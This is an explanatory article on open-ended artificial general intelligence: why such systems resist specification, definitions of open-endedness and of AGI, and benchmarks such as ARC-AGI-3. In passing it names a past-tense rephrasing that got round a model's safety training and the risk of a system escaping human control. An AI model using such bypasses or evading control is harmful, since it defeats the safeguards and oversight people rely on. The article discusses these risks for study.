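# Open-ended artificial general intelligence: systems with no fixed range of capabilities, and whether that range can be specified

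## What it means for an AI system to have no fixed range of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. For much of the history of AI, engineers built task-specific systems, which do one stated job, such as recognising speech or playing a board game. But nobody can list in advance every job an AGI would do. Some researchers also want "open-ended" systems, which would keep acquiring new abilities without end.

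Engineers know a lot about a task-specific system before they build it. One example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Before DeepMind wrote any code, it was already clear that the rules of Go are short, that every game ends with a winner, and that the obvious test is to count wins against strong opponents. AlphaGo can only play Go, though its moves may astonish professionals.

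A large language model can have an ability before anyone has a test for it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, to predict the next word, using more than 570 gigabytes of text. *From Natural Language to Simulations* (2022) recounts that early experiments then revealed that the model could write simple working programs in Python. OpenAI trained versions of GPT specifically on computer code only after this discovery.

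In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Center for Research on Foundation Models used the name "foundation models" for large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It acknowledged that the field lacked a clear understanding of what these models "are even capable of". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use a wider term, "general-purpose AI", for systems that can perform a variety of tasks. They count some models that predict the shapes of proteins as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other jobs, such as designing new peptides.

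A capability is something a system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has tried it. A system's range is the set of all its capabilities. AlphaGo's designers chose its range, but OpenAI had to test GPT-3 to learn what its range included.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers use "open-ended" for three different properties: nobody lists the system's tasks in advance, the system keeps acquiring new abilities, or the process that builds the system is a search with no fixed objective. A system can have any one of these without the other two, so an argument about one may not apply to the others.

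GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had listed in advance, but it had neither of the other properties. It was trained on a single objective throughout. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped changing when training ended, so people who later discovered new abilities in GPT-3 were mostly finding things it could already do. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) classes foundation models as general but not open-ended, on the grounds that an observer who had fully learned the training data would eventually find nothing new in the output. The paper acknowledges that this is complicated by developers retraining models on fresh data and by prompts that bring in material the training data lacked.

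AlphaGo is nearly the reverse case. It had one task and one objective, winning, yet throughout its training it kept finding ways to play that were new to experts. People who studied its games improved against it, and newer versions still beat them. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because their definition requires products that stay new to an observer who can still learn from them. Whether playing Go better is a new capability depends on how finely one divides abilities. It is one if beating a stronger opponent is a higher standard, but one could fairly object that it is not a new ability.

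Novelty search, an algorithm by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, is the cleanest example of search without an objective. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm makes many variants of a candidate solution, scores each against a goal and breeds from the best. Novelty search instead compares each candidate's behaviour with that of earlier candidates and breeds from those that differ most. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) reported in *Open-endedness* that simulated two-legged robots that could not walk learned to walk this way, and on average walked better than robots bred for walking. In a maze, though, the population soon reaches every place, and then there is little left to find except jittery variations on old routes. The search has no objective, but the person running it knows exactly what kind of thing it will produce, and the interesting results stop within days.

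The ability to keep acquiring new capabilities also comes in degrees. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, with language-model agents that have lasting memory somewhere between the two.

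Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, shows how a system can reach the middle of that continuum. A language model proposes the next task, and the agent revises its attempts until one works, then stores the successful skill in a library for reuse. This expands the system's range without changing the model's weights.

### From artificial life to a grand challenge

Search without an objective predates language models. It comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulation in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray designed the first replicator by hand but gave the programs no score to maximise. They either survived and copied themselves or died out. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe an arms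 race in which parasites evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which prey on parasites. But Tierra, like other digital worlds of its type, eventually began to repeat itself or stopped evolving.

Researchers also struggled to define success. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", measures of how open-ended a simulated world was, and a world named Geb later met the highest standard on these measures. According to Stanley and colleagues, this satisfied hardly anyone. An onlooker could see creatures learning to chase each other but little else.

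Their 2017 essay presented open-endedness as a grand challenge for computer science, comparable to AI but almost unknown. Their model was biological evolution, in effect a single run of a single algorithm that has gone on for billions of years and produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence. They argued that existing algorithms find new solutions to a fixed problem, whereas evolution also creates new problems. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made the giraffe's way of living possible. A process that did both might be a path to AI, perhaps the path. The analogy rests on very few known successes (evolution, and arguably human culture), and it leaves open whether anyone can engineer another. Machine-learning researchers took up the idea nonetheless. Ecoffet and colleagues traced the trend through the automated design of neural networks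 and saw its logical end in a search that carries out AI research by itself.

### What a specification does, and what a general system lacks

Engineers of bridges and aircraft try to avoid the surprises that artificial-life researchers hoped for. Their main tool is the specification, a statement made before testing of what a system should do, under what conditions, and what it must not do. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) say that specifications make it possible to divide a system into parts, reuse the parts, verify that the whole works, repair it when it doesn't, and let it make decisions without human supervision.

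A task can have a statement specification, which sets out what it should accomplish, and a solution specification, which sets out how to check the result. For a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the expected voltage and current at various points in the circuit are the solution specification. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0", the two are the same, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation.

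*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum essay by a safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, describes how demanding it is to specify and test an engineered system. For example, a sensor must report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, as long as its surroundings stay within stated bounds. Engineers model how the tolerances of each component affect the performance of the whole. They then compare the models with tests that produce many measurements as well as a pass or fail, because a mismatch points to something the models left out.

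A general-purpose system lacks much of this. Its users tell it what to do, usually in ordinary language and at the moment of use. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a person who wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out the details and gets the flight time from Italy to France. A clarifying question would fix that, but it would not help with tasks that nobody has yet conceived. The forum essay points out that when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed. An AGI that founded companies would be valuable largely because it could work out things nobody had told it.

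The conditions of use are missing too, because a chatbot's designers cannot specify in advance what people will type, as a sensor's designers can specify its temperature range. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. They add that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, so developers cannot work out a system's performance from its components, as an engineer would, or offer the quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

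The things the system must not do are better specified. One reader of the forum essay observed that AI companies already write very long documents about how a model should respond to requests for weapons or medical advice. Writing a prohibition is much easier than showing that a model will obey it in a situation nobody has tried. Several of the fixes that Stoica and colleagues recommend narrow the system's task. For a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, they recommend a rule defining a valid offer. That suits a sales assistant, but it gives up some generality in exchange for a requirement that can be tested.

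### Why an unlisted ability could be catastrophic

The basic risk argument is that developers test for the dangers they have thought of, but a system whose tasks nobody has listed may have capabilities outside those tests. Some of these may be dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to escape human control. If the system is already in wide use when someone discovers such an ability, the damage may be enormous and irreversible. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can't do so in time if the first failure is catastrophic.

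Systems that keep changing add a problem of timing, which Sheth and colleagues put formally. Let A be an artifact, meaning anything the system produces, such as a proof, a program or a new version of itself. Let h(A) be the harm it would do, and let M_t stand for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is the expected harm given that knowledge:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

The observer accepts an artifact when R_t(A) is no greater than some small limit ε. A safety certificate fails over time if one artifact falls within the limit and a later one exceeds it, so a single check at release is not enough for a system that keeps producing new artifacts. The formula doesn't imply that later artifacts are worse. Their novelty makes them harder to predict, but a surprise may be harmless.

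General-purpose systems are now capable enough that their lack of a fixed range of tasks is a practical concern. Bengio and colleagues reported that in late 2025, AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. In mathematics, AI has gone from gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions to settling famous problems that had been open for decades.

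The clearest case of a model gaining a dangerous ability that was not a target of its training comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over its predecessor on many benchmarks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The model found thousands of bugs in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software, 99% of them still unpatched when Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* appeared. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so that they could fix the flaws first. The case supports only part of the argument, because Anthropic did test for the ability and found it before any general release,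 and breaking software is closely related to writing it.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

Hughes and colleagues hold that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because a fixed store of human data will not take a system beyond what people already know. Other researchers want to define general intelligence by a list of abilities or a measure, which would make it easier to test whether a system is AGI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres reject the goal of building AGI. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system for safety the way engineers can test a system with a specific application. Ecoffet and colleagues expect people to pursue open-ended search, and ask how to guide it while it runs without destroying the creativity that makes it useful.

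Much of this disagreement turns on four questions that evidence can address:

- Do today's systems keep gaining new abilities, or do they level off as Tierra and AdA did?
- Can anyone predict a new ability before building the system that has it?
- Can testing reveal everything a finished system can do?
- Can designers or lawmakers limit a system's range and make the limit hold?

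## The case that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) is AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any such AI must be open-ended. Their argument depends on a more exact definition of "open-ended" than artificial-life researchers had used.

### Novelty and learnability

The definition involves a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be the papers of a research laboratory or the successive versions of a Go program. The observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what will come later. The notation is short:

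- t is the number of artifacts the observer has seen so far.
- T is the position of a later artifact that the observer tries to predict.
- ℓ(t, T) is the loss, meaning how wrong the observer's prediction of artifact T is after seeing the first t.
- E[…] is the average over any randomness in the system.

The system shows novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

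If the observer stops learning at some moment, then for any artifact the system produces after that, it will later produce one that is harder for the observer to predict.

The system is learnable if, for every T and every pair of earlier moments t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A sequence is learnable if seeing more of it always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. Physics is an informal example. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but studying each theory helps with the next.

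Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show why they need both novelty and learnability. The first shows uniform random static. The viewer's predictions improve at first, as the viewer learns how the static is distributed. After that, no future frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static is learnable but not novel. The second television switches at intervals to a new and arbitrary pattern. It is novel because every switch may surprise the viewer, but it is not learnable, because a longer viewing history does not help the viewer predict the next pattern.

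### Whose surprise, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, and an alien who knew far more about aerospace would find nothing new. An engineering student would find the designs new and could learn from them. The same holds for AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find its play novel, while an average player would eventually stop learning from it because its style had become too strange.

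The observer also chooses the loss, which determines what counts as a bad prediction. For a research student reading a stack of papers, the loss should depend on the methods and ignore the fonts. But the observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could throw away the system's artifacts, invent better ones, and credit the system with them.

A system is finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if both conditions hold for all artifacts up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however long the observer watches. For example, someone reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles finds each new subject surprising, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader's memory is full. The sequence then stops being learnable for that reader, although the articles are the same. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for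 instance, will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

A numerical example shows how little the two conditions demand. Suppose the expected loss is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = 1 − 2^−(T − t)

| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss for T = 13 | Loss for T = 14 | Loss for T = 15 | Loss for T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

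The loss rises along each row, so the system is novel, and it decreases down each column, so the system is learnable. Both patterns hold for all t and T, so the system is infinitely open-ended, even though the loss never exceeds 1. The artifacts get harder to predict forever, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The definition doesn't imply that the system's range of capabilities is unbounded.

A simple machine has exactly this loss. It displays a random number between 0 and 1 and flips a coin at each step. On heads it keeps the number, and on tails it replaces it with a new random one. The observer's best guess about any later display is the current number, which will be right only if every flip in between comes up heads. That has probability 2^−(T − t), so if the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the formula above. The machine therefore satisfies the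 definition even though it can only display numbers.

The observer also never understands this machine any better. The observer's guess about the next display is wrong half the time, whether the observer has seen ten displays or ten million. The loss for artifact 20 falls only because the observer's information becomes more recent. Hughes and colleagues' definition of learnability does not distinguish this drop in loss from real learning.

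### From the definition to superhuman AI

The argument that ASI must be open-ended runs as follows:

1. ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses them must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended.
4. A bigger dataset is unlikely to solve this. A system learns to make discoveries by trying things and adapting to the results, and people seldom record that process fully.
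5. The fastest path to ASI is therefore to combine foundation models, which have broad knowledge and some sense of what people find interesting, with algorithms that keep generating and testing new ideas.

The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended is weaker than it looks. When Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended, they count the successive versions of the program during training as its artifacts. If training stops, the remaining version produces no new versions to surprise an observer, but it still plays better than any human. A frozen system that did equally well across a wide range of tasks would meet their definition of ASI. AlphaGo is good evidence that an open-ended process can build a superhuman system, but it doesn't show that the finished system must be open-ended.

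A defender could reply that people learn from a frozen system and may catch up, as Go players improved by studying AlphaGo. The AI would then have to keep improving to stay at a level no human can match. This is a fair reply for skills that people can acquire by study, but people still can't match a pocket calculator at arithmetic, even though its abilities are fixed.

Learnability creates a different problem, because an ASI might be so far ahead of people that no one could follow its work. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers. They could still call it open-ended for another observer, perhaps the AI itself, since their definition allows this. Or they could restrict their claim to an ASI that keeps people informed as it advances. They do want that kind of ASI, but developers would have to aim for it, because it does not follow from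 superhuman ability.

The claim about fixed datasets relies on the same reasoning as the television static example. If a model could learn the distribution of its training data, an observer could too, and would then stop being surprised. But this assumes an observer who can absorb the whole dataset, which no person can do. AlphaGo would also stop being novel to an ideal observer who knew the perfect strategy. If the observers are human, AlphaGo counts as open-ended, and a foundation model may too for a while, since Hughes and colleagues concede that one can appear open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough. By that standard, their case against foundation models rests on evidence from narrower subjects such as planning, where models of the time often failed to produce solutions that were both new and correct.

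There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a fixed dataset sets a fixed limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that processing existing data can yield something new and useful to an observer with limited computing power. In classical information theory, applying a deterministic procedure to data cannot create information, but the paper traces this result partly to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. It proposes a measure, epiplexity, of what a limited observer can learn from data. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, yet experts learned a great deal from AlphaGo's moves.

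Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset sufficient for ASI can exist, since any ASI that is built will have used some total quantity of data. They claim only that nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. This prediction is most convincing where new facts come only from experiment, such as the side effects of a drug that nobody has taken. It is less convincing in mathematics, where the consequences of known axioms are already fixed and the difficulty is finding them. Even there, a system has to search for proofs and check them, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommend. Developers now also train leading models by trial and error on tasks, so the 2024 description of a model that passively absorbs a fixed dataset fits them less well.

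### Why a fixed goal can block discovery

Hughes and colleagues took the idea of combining novelty with interest from Lehman and Stanley, the inventors of novelty search. Lehman and Stanley's separate argument for open-ended methods, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), is that an ambitious goal usually gives poor guidance on how to reach it. The intermediate discoveries, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal. Humans descend from flatworms, but someone breeding animals to resemble humans would have had little reason to keep a flatworm. A fixed goal therefore either misleads the search, which gets stuck, or is reached and leaves nothing further to search for.

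Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. Users have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from pictures whose recent ancestors did not resemble those objects. Users who set out to make a particular kind of image were often frustrated. In follow-up work, Brian Woolley and Stanley set some of the finished pictures as targets, and the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

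Mazes allow a more controlled comparison. In an experiment that Lehman and Stanley describe in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze with dead ends that pass close to the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, using the average distance to the k nearest of those finishing points:

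ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's finishing point and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. The score does not depend on the goal, yet novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, about the same as choosing robots at random, which solved it in 4.

Novelty search's advantage depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could score as novel by wandering into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-based search. In a later test on 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search again solved more than goal-based search, but no method reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route was longer than about 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search does not solve every problem.

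One objection is that novelty is itself an objective. Advocates of novelty search reply that an objective in the usual sense specifies where the search should end up, while novelty is measured against where it has already been. The distinction is reasonable, but the experimenter still has to decide which differences count. In the maze, measuring only the finishing point gave the search a good deal of information about what mattered.

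These experiments show that pursuing a goal directly can fail badly when the route is misleading, but not that this happens with every fixed objective. After AlphaGo had learned to predict human experts' moves, it trained by playing against itself with the single objective of winning. Its opponent improved along with it, and each version was a stepping stone to the next. Lehman and Stanley note that such arms races often stall or fall into cycles, so AlphaGo's success does not refute them, but it does mean that an open-ended system can have a fixed goal.

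### Intelligence as a process

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, take a more radical position in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They start from a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They object that this definition assumes there is already an agent, an environment separate from it, and a goal. General intelligence, they argue, begins before there is a given problem to solve, when something forms or identifies the problem.

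They therefore treat intelligence as a process, which they call individuation, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In individuation, elements that start with no settled relation to each other interact until they form a coordinated whole. One example they give is an argument between two people. Neither person knows how it will end, each changes what the other says next, and any understanding they reach did not exist in either of them beforehand. Evolution is the larger example. We can describe an eye as the solution to a problem only once eyes exist.

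The distinction between an object's properties and its capacities matters for whether anyone can specify a general system. An object's properties are more or less fixed, but its capacities to affect other things depend on what it interacts with. There is no limit to what it might interact with, so nobody can list all its capacities. The same is plausibly true of a language model. Its weights are fixed after training, but what people can do with it depends on the tools, data and other programs they connect to it, including ones that don't exist yet.

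Weinbaum and Veitas accept that open-ended intelligence is "inherently unpredictable as to its final products" and so hard to put to use. They sketch a measure that would combine how much a system's parts depend on one another with how many distinct behaviours the whole system can show. But they give no formula for combining the two, and they list measurement among their open questions.

Weinbaum and Veitas's view would make Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that superhuman AI must be open-ended true almost by definition, since a system that only pursued given goals would lack the most general kind of intelligence. It would also make that conclusion very hard to test. An AI could surpass people at every task anyone set it and still lack this kind of intelligence, and it isn't clear what observation would reveal the lack. Weinbaum and Veitas also apply their view very widely, finding limited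 forms of intelligence in rivers, galaxies and wars.

### Novelty without growing competence

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object more precisely that a system can meet the definition by Hughes and colleagues by continually producing novel, learnable things without getting better at anything. The coin-flipping display is an extreme case. Zhu and Van Roy want a definition under which an agent must keep acquiring useful knowledge to keep improving.

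They work with bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. At each step an agent chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing beforehand how much each action tends to pay. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action and ρ for some level of expected reward. The "bit-equivalent" of ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn ρ on average:

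B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), given that the expected reward of A is at least ρ

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how closely the action reflects the facts. If an agent always presses the same button, the mutual information is zero, and so is the bit-equivalent of any reward it can expect, however large. Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

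One definition of an open-ended environment scores an agent by converting its expected reward at each step into a bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first T steps. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. This definition applies to the world a system learns in rather than to the system's output, and it involves no observer.

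An environment with finitely many actions can never pass this test. If the actions are 1,000 buttons, for example, identifying one takes at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, or about ten yes-or-no questions, so no attainable level of reward can require more. The agent may keep learning, for example by measuring each button's average reward more precisely, but eventually the extra knowledge does not help it choose.

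Infinitely many actions are not enough either. If the buttons' payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one, so after T steps it can do no better than pick the best of the at most T buttons it has tried. The average bit-equivalent is then at most log T, which is less than 14 nats after a million steps. That growth is far too slow to count as open-ended.

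Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable linear bandit". An agent faces an endless row of switches. At each step it turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. The values are unknown and follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% are positive. An agent that knew the first 1,000 values would turn on only the switches with positive values and receive about 83 on average. Knowing 2,000 would double that. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so an agent whose reward keeps growing must also keep learning.

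Standard methods such as Thompson sampling fail here. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for every unknown and acts as if the draw were correct. Infinitely many untested switches always look profitable under such a draw, and the agent can't turn them all on. An agent that considers only the first M switches avoids this problem, but its bit-equivalent can never exceed M log 2, so an agent has to keep enlarging what it is trying to learn. Zhu and Van Roy show that an agent succeeds if it works in periods that double in length and increases the number of switches it considers in proportion.

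The environment is still open-ended in a variant that squeezes every reward into the range from 0 to 1, because getting closer to a perfect score always takes more knowledge. Each time the gap to a perfect score shrinks tenfold, the lower bound on the information needed rises by about 4.6 nats. But an agent in that variant would soon be learning more and more for tiny improvements. The bit-equivalent measures how much an agent must know to perform at a given level, which may have little to do with how much the performance is worth.

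The limit on finite choices is also not very restrictive. A system that writes texts of exactly 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible outputs. If each text is one action, the environment is not open-ended, but the limit is about 11,500 nats per choice. The system could become extremely capable before reaching it. The same is true of Go if a complete strategy counts as one action. Go is then not open-ended, although Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as a leading example of an open-ended system.

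Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandit problems, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next. Science and engineering are not bandit problems, since one invention often makes others possible. Their theorems also do not establish whether any real activity resembles the endless row of switches. If the tasks people care about do, an AI that stopped learning would eventually fall behind one that continued, but if those tasks are more like the 1,000 buttons, an AI could learn everything that matters, stop, and remain superhuman.

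## Attempts to define general intelligence by a list or a measure

Some researchers think the goal of AGI can be stated precisely enough to test whether a system has reached it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that scores a system across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns. Other definitions rank systems by level or score them on a fixed list of human abilities. If one of these worked, it would partly answer critics who say nobody can test an undefined system for safety.

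### A sum over every environment

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
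- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment.

Simpler environments count for more. One that a 10-bit program can generate has a weight of 2^−10, or about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has about a millionth. The formula doesn't refer to humans, so it applies equally to a thermostat, a dog or an AI.

Nobody can compute the measure, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. If one could, a program much shorter than a million bits could use it to find and generate the first environment that no program under a million bits can generate, which is a contradiction.

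The formula also leaves the choice of programming language open. This choice affects the length of the shortest program and can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that anyone would have to solve practical challenges before building a test from their definition.

### Learning efficiency and levels of performance

Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. If one program reaches a given standard at chess after 1,000 games and another needs 10 million, the first has learned more from less. Leaving aside some weights, Chollet's score for a task is

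generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, priors are the relevant knowledge built into it, and experience is what it then learns from. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula can't be computed exactly either. The overall score is an average across a stated scope of tasks, chosen by whoever applies the formula. Chollet chose tasks that people can do, and he called human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

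*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso, and the chatbots of 2023 were general but only "emerging", the lowest level above no AI. These levels make it possible to discuss progress without a single threshold. But a competent AGI has to reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks, and the paper does not specify the tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest might therefore qualify under one list but not another.

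### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list has ten domains, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

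| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
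| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a gap that a single benchmark of difficult questions would have missed. OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so the total of 57% reflects the state of AI in October 2025.

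The list specifies much more than the other definitions do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that its domains come from a theory that AI developers can't revise to suit themselves. The paper also finds that the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for combining scores are still discretionary. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other domains' weights were reduced to compensate, GPT-5's total would fall to about 51%. If the total were a geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, GPT-5 would score zero.

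Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the human model they started with, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They do not try to measure economically valuable expertise, and their standard is one educated person rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people.

For mathematics, that standard is now far too low to distinguish between leading models. GPT-5 already had the maximum score in 2025. Since then, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge has worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Neither that proof nor Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws would add a point to the score. Such a list states the minimum that an AGI must be able to do, so a perfect score would not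 limit the system's range.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning

Chollet's approach tests how well a system picks up new skills rather than checking it against a list of them. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. The first two use puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Faisal reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85% in the foundation's annual competition.

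High scores on such puzzles may partly reflect practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark, yet the model's reasoning referred to the colour that the benchmark uses for each number.

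ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The designers made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

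The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

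At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores then rose very quickly and came to depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and returns its moves. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

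| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

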